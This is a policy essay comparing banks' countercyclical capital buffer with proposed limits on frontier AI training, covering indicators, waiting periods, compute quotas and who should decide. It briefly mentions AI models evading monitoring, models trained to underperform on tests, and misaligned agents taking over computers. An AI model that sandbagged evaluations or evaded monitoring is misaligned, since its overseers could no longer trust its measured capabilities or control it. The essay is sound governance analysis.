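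Making capital requirements more stable and disclosing the stress-test models would not necessarily reduce the capital banks hold. Stable requirements are easier for banks to plan around, and a public agency should be able to explain its models. But a bank that knows how the test works can choose loans whose risks the test understates, and a steadier requirement does not give the Federal Reserve a buffer to release in a crisis.

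The British and American changes to leverage rules both aim to make it cheaper for banks to support government bond markets while governments have a lot of debt to sell. This could explain why authorities loosened the rules during a boom without wanting to encourage AI investment. Cheaper borrowing for one kind of market activity can still finance another, as the British committee recognised in the case of hedge funds.

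### What a bank buffer cannot reach

Even a high American buffer would not affect most AI financing. No bank has to hold capital against the financing when a technology company sells a bond to a pension fund, a private fund lends its investors' money, or a chipmaker invests in its own customer. AI companies with access to all of these sources can replace a bank loan more easily than the Spanish firms that switched from one bank to another.

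A buffer would also add little to the costs of companies that did borrow from banks. With the funding costs assumed earlier, a 2.5% buffer adds about 0.15 percentage points to the cost of a loan with a risk weight of 100%. That is $15m a year on a $10bn loan for a data centre. A company that expects the project to earn $2.5bn a year would hardly change its plans.

The credit-to-GDP gap might not show the boom either. $305bn is about 1% of American national income, so even if all of it were new debt on top of normal borrowing, it would widen the gap by only about one percentage point in a year, too little on its own to justify a buffer under the Basel formula. A measure of total debt is slow to pick up a boom concentrated in a few very large companies.

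Banks are still connected to the boom. They lend to private credit funds, finance hedge funds' share purchases, and sell part of the risk on their loans to outside investors. The British committee warned in June that losses could return to banks through such links. A larger buffer would help banks bear those losses.

### Tools that would reach further

Authorities have other ways to restrain AI finance, but different bodies hold them.

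| Source of finance | Tool that could restrain it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Fuller disclosure; limits on what insurers may hold | Securities and insurance regulators |
| Private credit funds | Limits on the funds' own borrowing | Securities regulators |
| Bank loans to those funds | Higher risk weights or caps on exposure | Bank regulators |
| Shares bought with borrowed money | Minimum down payments, called margins | Securities regulators; the Federal Reserve in the United States |
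| Borrowing of every kind | Interest rates | Central banks |

Interest rates affect every lender. A rise of one percentage point would add $100m a year to the cost of the $10bn data centre loan, nearly seven times as much as the 2.5% buffer would. Rates have been rising. The Bank of England raised its main rate to 4% in November 2026, according to its monetary policy minutes, *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026). The ECB describes major central banks worldwide tightening policy in response to inflation fuelled by higher energy prices.

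Central banks did not raise interest rates to slow the AI boom, and doing so would hurt other borrowers. A family with a variable-rate mortgage would pay more, while a technology company with large profits might keep building. The British committee already sees higher rates weakening some households' finances and adding to pressure on government debt. A central bank with an inflation target would also struggle to justify higher rates once inflation had fallen, however risky AI finance looked.

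Rules for particular lenders would be more precise. For example, British law lets the Financial Policy Committee require banks to hold more capital against loans to other financial firms, which could make borrowing from British banks more expensive for private credit funds. But the funds could still lend their investors' money, so the measure would protect banks more than it restrained the boom.

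Margin rules act directly on share prices. If an investor must put up $50 of every $100 of shares, a 10% fall in the price wipes out a fifth of the investor's stake. If the investor has put up only $10, the same fall wipes out the whole stake, and the lender may sell the shares at once, pushing the price down further. Since 1934 the Federal Reserve has had the power to limit borrowing against shares, and it has kept its main limit at 50% since 1974. Hedge funds can often avoid that limit by using derivatives or special accounts with their brokers, so an effective rule would need to cover those too.

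So far authorities have mostly gathered information about lenders outside the banking system. In June 2026 the Bank of England published a scenario of a severe global downturn and asked banks and private-market firms how they would respond. The exercise should show where losses might spread, which is a sensible first step when so many of the contracts are private, but it does not limit anyone's lending. The Bank has otherwise urged firms to understand their exposures and test them against harsher assumptions, and firms can ignore that advice while the boom remains profitable.

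Securities regulators could do more, but their main job is usually to protect investors and keep markets fair. Such a regulator may see no reason to stop a professional investor from making a risky loan with full information. The risk to the whole system comes from many such loans at once, and the ECB argues that rules for non-bank lenders should account for it. Until legislators give someone the task of addressing that risk, financial stability committees can identify the danger in AI finance but must persuade other regulators to act on much of it.

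## What carries over to an authority that restrains AI development

A regulator with power over every lender could make AI development more expensive, but it could not decide which systems a company may train or release. A government that wanted to control those decisions would need a different authority. In *The AI power paradox* (August 2023), Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, suggested financial regulation as a model for one. They called their approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential policy. Its goal is to reduce risks to global stability without choking off innovation.

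They wanted at least three new international arrangements:

- a scientific panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to assess what AI can do and what harm it may cause;
- an arms-control regime to monitor advanced chips and data centres, which Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) would have the United States, China and their largest technology companies set up together;
- a Geotechnology Stability Board to watch for AI threats to world stability and coordinate the response.

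The board was based on the Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators from many countries discuss threats to the financial system. The Financial Stability Board can only make recommendations, but the AI board would have been able to take down any extremely dangerous model that was published, or direct national authorities to do so.

The financial record does not support the claim in Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) that macroprudential governance operates "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises its importance. Finance ministries sit on most financial stability committees, presidents choose the people who vote on the American buffer, and Britain's finance minister wrote to the Bank of England's committee about the proposals he expected. *The AI power paradox* is more realistic, since it would let governments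 keep a final veto and concedes that few powerful groups want to contain AI.

### What governments have built since

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a form of the scientific panel, with 40 members, which writes reports and has no power over companies. On arms control, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets governments warn each other, but it does not let either side check what the other is training.

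Nobody has created the stability board. Bremmer and Suleyman left out all three arrangements when they restated their principles four months later in the IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023).

National and regional bodies have some powers, but none that works like the buffer. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It lets the European Commission tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also change the amount of computing power above which a model faces extra duties. Both powers concern models on the European market, and neither is a limit on training that the Commission could tighten in one year and relax in the next. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot block them. New laws in California and New York mainly require large AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

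The American federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Its main commitments are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?*), though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine 2026).

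So far, only developers have tightened a limit on AI development. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind. It also waits 14 days before using such a model for research that would make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September.

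### Why companies may need a public body

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so it has a reason to seek an agreement with them. Amodei set out the first version of his plan in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), where he called for AI companies in democratic countries to set common limits. He warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

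Competition law is the likely obstacle to an agreement among rival AI companies to slow down. Such an agreement could well be illegal, even if the companies' motives were good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price in order to protect public safety.

A legal requirement would avoid this problem, because each company would be following the law rather than a deal with its competitors. Similarly, any bank could choose to hold extra capital, but under the buffer it doesn't have to worry that its rivals will hold less.

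Legislators could instead exempt safety agreements from competition law, but the companies would then decide how fast to develop AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to trusting them with that decision, noting that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing development. A leading company might sincerely fear the technology and also benefit from a limit that stops others catching up.

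### The buffer's parts and their AI counterparts

| Part of the buffer | Closest AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator: the credit-to-GDP gap | A measure of model capability | Several, none agreed |
| Instrument: extra capital | Limits on computing power for research, or a waiting period | Voluntary versions only |
| Trigger: the Basel formula | A capability level that companies may not pass without better safeguards | Proposed |
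| Notice: up to 12 months | Time to adjust before a limit applies | No |
| Release: a cut in a crisis | Relaxation once safeguards improve | No |
| Reciprocity | Other countries enforcing the same limit | No |
| Deciding body | An agency that can block training | Proposed |

#### Choosing an indicator

Companies train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how poor its predictions are. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

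In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure based on the first stage and another way of expressing loss. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

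Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with his company's loss curve. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and a company can change its measured loss by altering how it trains a model or formats the test. A limit on loss could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

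According to the figures in the summary, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of overall capability, while its o3 model had a higher loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. The second model looks much closer to a limit, even though it predicts no better. Measuring loss per character would fix this distortion, but not the other problems.

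Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures have weaknesses too. Lewis (2026, *General capability*) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, so a one-point gain may mean a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. The Basel formula relies on equal steps, since each extra point on the credit gap adds about 0.31 percentage points to the buffer. METR's evaluators report that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

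An authority would also need data that companies prefer to keep secret. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions about risk. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Bank supervisors can demand confidential data by law, and an AI authority would need the same right.

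#### Choosing an instrument

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to an adjustable buffer. The government would require each company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to serving customers (perhaps 70%) and another to published safety research (perhaps 25%). It would adjust these minimums as it measured what the models could do.

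For a company with a million chips, those minimums leave 50,000 for everything else, including research on more capable models. If the government lowered them to 50% and 20%, the company would have 300,000 for these uses. The authority could therefore tighten or relax the limit by degrees, which it could not do with a ban.

Auditors would have to check how companies used their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log each job but warn that simple records would not stop a company determined to cheat. They think extra checks could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, the checks would be accurate enough to enforce a 20% limit on capability research but not a 5% limit, which is smaller than the error.

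A waiting period would be simpler to enforce. Amodei proposes that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months as one option. If a company builds a better model every 120 days, and each model is essential for building the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

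#### Trigger and notice

Pachocki proposes "common limits" that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know which ones. The Basel formula sets a rate for every level of the credit gap, whereas Pachocki's proposal sets a stopping point and a condition for going further. Someone would still have to decide whether a company had met the condition, and the company would have a great deal of money at stake.

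The recent acceleration also makes a long notice period risky. Suppose a company's best model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 and the authority wants to stop the company at 0.70. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, the company would take about four and a half years to reach that level. At the 2026 pace it would take less than eight months, so a limit with 12 months' notice would take effect too late. A company that knew the limit was coming might also hurry to finish a training run before then.

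A company can stop a training run much faster than a bank can build up capital. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, though more preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective. A short notice period therefore seems reasonable for a limit on new training, and a longer one for changes that affect existing customers.

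#### Release, reciprocity and the deciding body

Financial authorities release the buffer when a crisis begins, but an AI authority would probably tighten its limit after a serious incident and relax it as safeguards improved. The financial record offers little guidance on relaxing a limit under those conditions. Authorities cut the buffer quickly in 2020 because almost nobody objected. An AI authority could face demands to relax its limit from the day it took effect, before anyone knew whether that was safe. It might also need emergency exceptions, since the most capable models may be the best defence against a cyberattack. Anthropic already exempts safety and security work from its 14-day wait.

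Reciprocity would be harder for AI than for banking. A company can train a model in one country and serve users in another, so the important decision belongs to the country where the model is trained. Other countries could refuse to admit models that broke the limit, but no group of countries has agreed to do this. The United States could still achieve a lot alone, because many of the leading companies are American. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, by leaving Chinese companies with weaker models to copy or steal.

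Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) explains that Amodei wants a qualified government agency to decide whether to block a model's training or release if its capabilities outrun its safeguards, while OpenAI's rival plan names no government role or means of enforcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and are preparing AI legislation in the Senate, but any bill still needs the president's signature.

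### How well the comparison fits

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) warns of an "analogy trap" in which policymakers force AI into legal categories made for older technologies, but it accepts that institutions normally learn by analogy. The comparison with the buffer is useful in some respects but misleading in others.

The biggest difference is that the buffer mainly helps banks absorb losses, whereas a limit on training would prevent an activity. The buffer's success in a bust is therefore weak evidence about whether a limit on AI development would work.

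Caps on mortgages are closer to a limit on AI research than the countercyclical buffer is, since they forbid certain loans instead of making the lender safer. They seem to slow household borrowing, which suggests a direct limit on AI research could also have an effect. But Müller found the clearest signs of election pressure in rules on household credit, and an AI limit might face similar pressure from companies, investors and people waiting for new products.

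AI policy could also include something more like a buffer. Companies could keep staff and computing power ready to respond to an incident, or carry insurance against the harm they cause. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants companies to remain liable for damage when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety regulations. These measures would help with harms that money can repair.

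Governments could rescue banks after 2008, but they may be unable to reverse some AI harms, such as people losing control of powerful AI systems. That is a reason to act on weaker evidence than a bank regulator would need. But many possible AI harms look more like a financial crisis. Amodei fears that a large group of misaligned AI agents could soon take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be terrible but not necessarily permanent.

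Bank regulators can test an indicator such as the credit gap against decades of past crises. AI has had alarming incidents but no completed cycle in which rapid development ended in catastrophe or settled down safely. An AI authority could not use history to estimate how often an indicator would give false alarms, so it would depend more on its members' judgement, which outsiders would find harder to check than a tested indicator.

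Competition between countries may be the hardest problem. A country that makes its banks safer gains something even if its neighbours do nothing. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that the United States and China each see AI as a zero-sum contest. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each day of waiting shortened that lead by a day, a single 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of it.

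Leakage would also matter more for AI than for banking. Britain's tighter bank rules still reduced lending, even though foreign branches replaced part of what was lost. Bremmer and Suleyman think AI rules need to be almost watertight, because one dangerous model could do enormous damage. That seems too strict a test for whether to act at all. If new dangers appear first in the most capable models, slowing the few companies that build them would give everyone more time to prepare, even if others eventually caught up.

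### When restraint would be the wrong decision

Slower development would also slow progress on the problems AI could help solve. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and deaths like his, which happen before a treatment arrives, are also irreversible.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe could be and how much the delay reduces the risk. Suppose a six-month delay causes 500,000 extra deaths. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 16,000. If the worst plausible disaster would kill a million people, the delay must cut the chance by more than 50 percentage points.

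These numbers are invented, but they show why reasonable people can disagree so sharply. The more likely someone thinks human extinction is, the less confident they need to be that the delay will help in order to support it. But if the delay gave the lead to a less careful country or company, it could make extinction more likely, and then it would be a mistake even if it sacrificed little.

An AI authority that reviewed the evidence every few months and repeatedly chose not to tighten might be doing its job well, as many bank regulators probably were when they left the buffer at zero before 2020. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. An authority created that year and eager to prove its worth might have imposed a pause anyway.

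Many people think it should make that choice now. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the first version, though several heads of rival companies welcomed it. A slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips, but Huang's interest in the outcome does not make him wrong. A fair process would require the authority to estimate what people would lose from a limit as well as what they might gain.

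### Standing limits and published rules

Legislators could apply a modest limit all the time or leave the authority to impose one when it sees danger. The spread of the neutral rate favours a standing limit, because authorities built buffers more readily once they no longer had to prove a boom was under way. For AI, the law could require a waiting period for every significantly more capable model and let the authority lengthen or shorten it.

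A standing limit would do some harm even when the danger was low, and because AI changes quickly, a wait of a fixed number of days could soon become pointless or excessive. Legislators could reduce that risk by starting with a short wait that expires after two years unless they renew it. They should not expect too much from it, though, since experience with the neutral buffer rate in banking did not establish that authorities would tighten further in a boom. The case for some standing protection is probably stronger for AI than it was for banking, because AI has no reliable indicator of danger.

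The authority could also publish a rule linking its measurements to its decisions and explain any departure from it. The Basel Committee chose this approach, but the rates European authorities announced were almost unrelated to its formula. A duty to explain therefore does little to make officials follow a poor rule. It can still expose disagreement, as the Federal Reserve's published vote and speeches did in 2019.

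Companies might respond to a published rule by changing whatever it measured. If the rule used loss, they could shift effort into reinforcement learning, and if it used tests, they could train a model to do badly on them. Keeping some of the tests secret and using several indicators would make this harder. The authority could also show commercially sensitive evidence to a committee of legislators and publish the rest. Companies have already begun to release useful figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

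### Who decides, and how far the powers reach

The financial evidence gives little reason to exclude elected politicians completely. Edge and Liang found that countries were more likely to use the buffer where a committee or finance ministry had a formal role, although they had few cases. A limit on AI development would also affect national defence, jobs and the balance of power between companies and the state. Under Tucker's conditions for delegation, choices of that size should not be left to unelected officials.

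But a government may be the body most reluctant to act. It may want to stay ahead of a rival country, take credit for a boom, or please companies investing in its voters' towns. One compromise, drawn from Norway and Denmark, is for experts to publish a recommendation and a minister to decide. Legislators could strengthen it by making the recommendation take effect after, say, 30 days unless the minister publicly overruled it. The minister could then no longer block a recommendation by ignoring it, and voters would know who was responsible. Long, staggered terms for the experts would make it harder for one government to choose them all, though a determined president could still appoint people who shared his views.

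The authority would also need powers that still applied as AI development changed. California and New York aim their main rules at companies with at least $500m in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. A new company with rich investors and few customers could build a powerful model with less revenue than that. A threshold based on computing power or model size may work no better, because developers learn to get similar results from smaller models and less computing power. Bremmer and Suleyman noted that three years after OpenAI released its GPT-3 model, open-source teams had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size.

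Companies could also relabel capability research to avoid the limits. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors counting doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly including harmless work does less damage than missing important work. Counting all research would be easiest to enforce, but it would also restrict the safety research that the slowdown is meant to allow time for.

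An authority that can decide who may train AI, and keep widening its own reach, could itself become dangerous. A government might use it to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Start-ups already dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. Legislators could let the authority extend its rules to a new company or method for six months, after which the extension would need their approval. They could also give companies a quick appeal to a court.

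Even a well-drafted power can fall out of use. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. It did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014. One got the decision overturned in court, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018.
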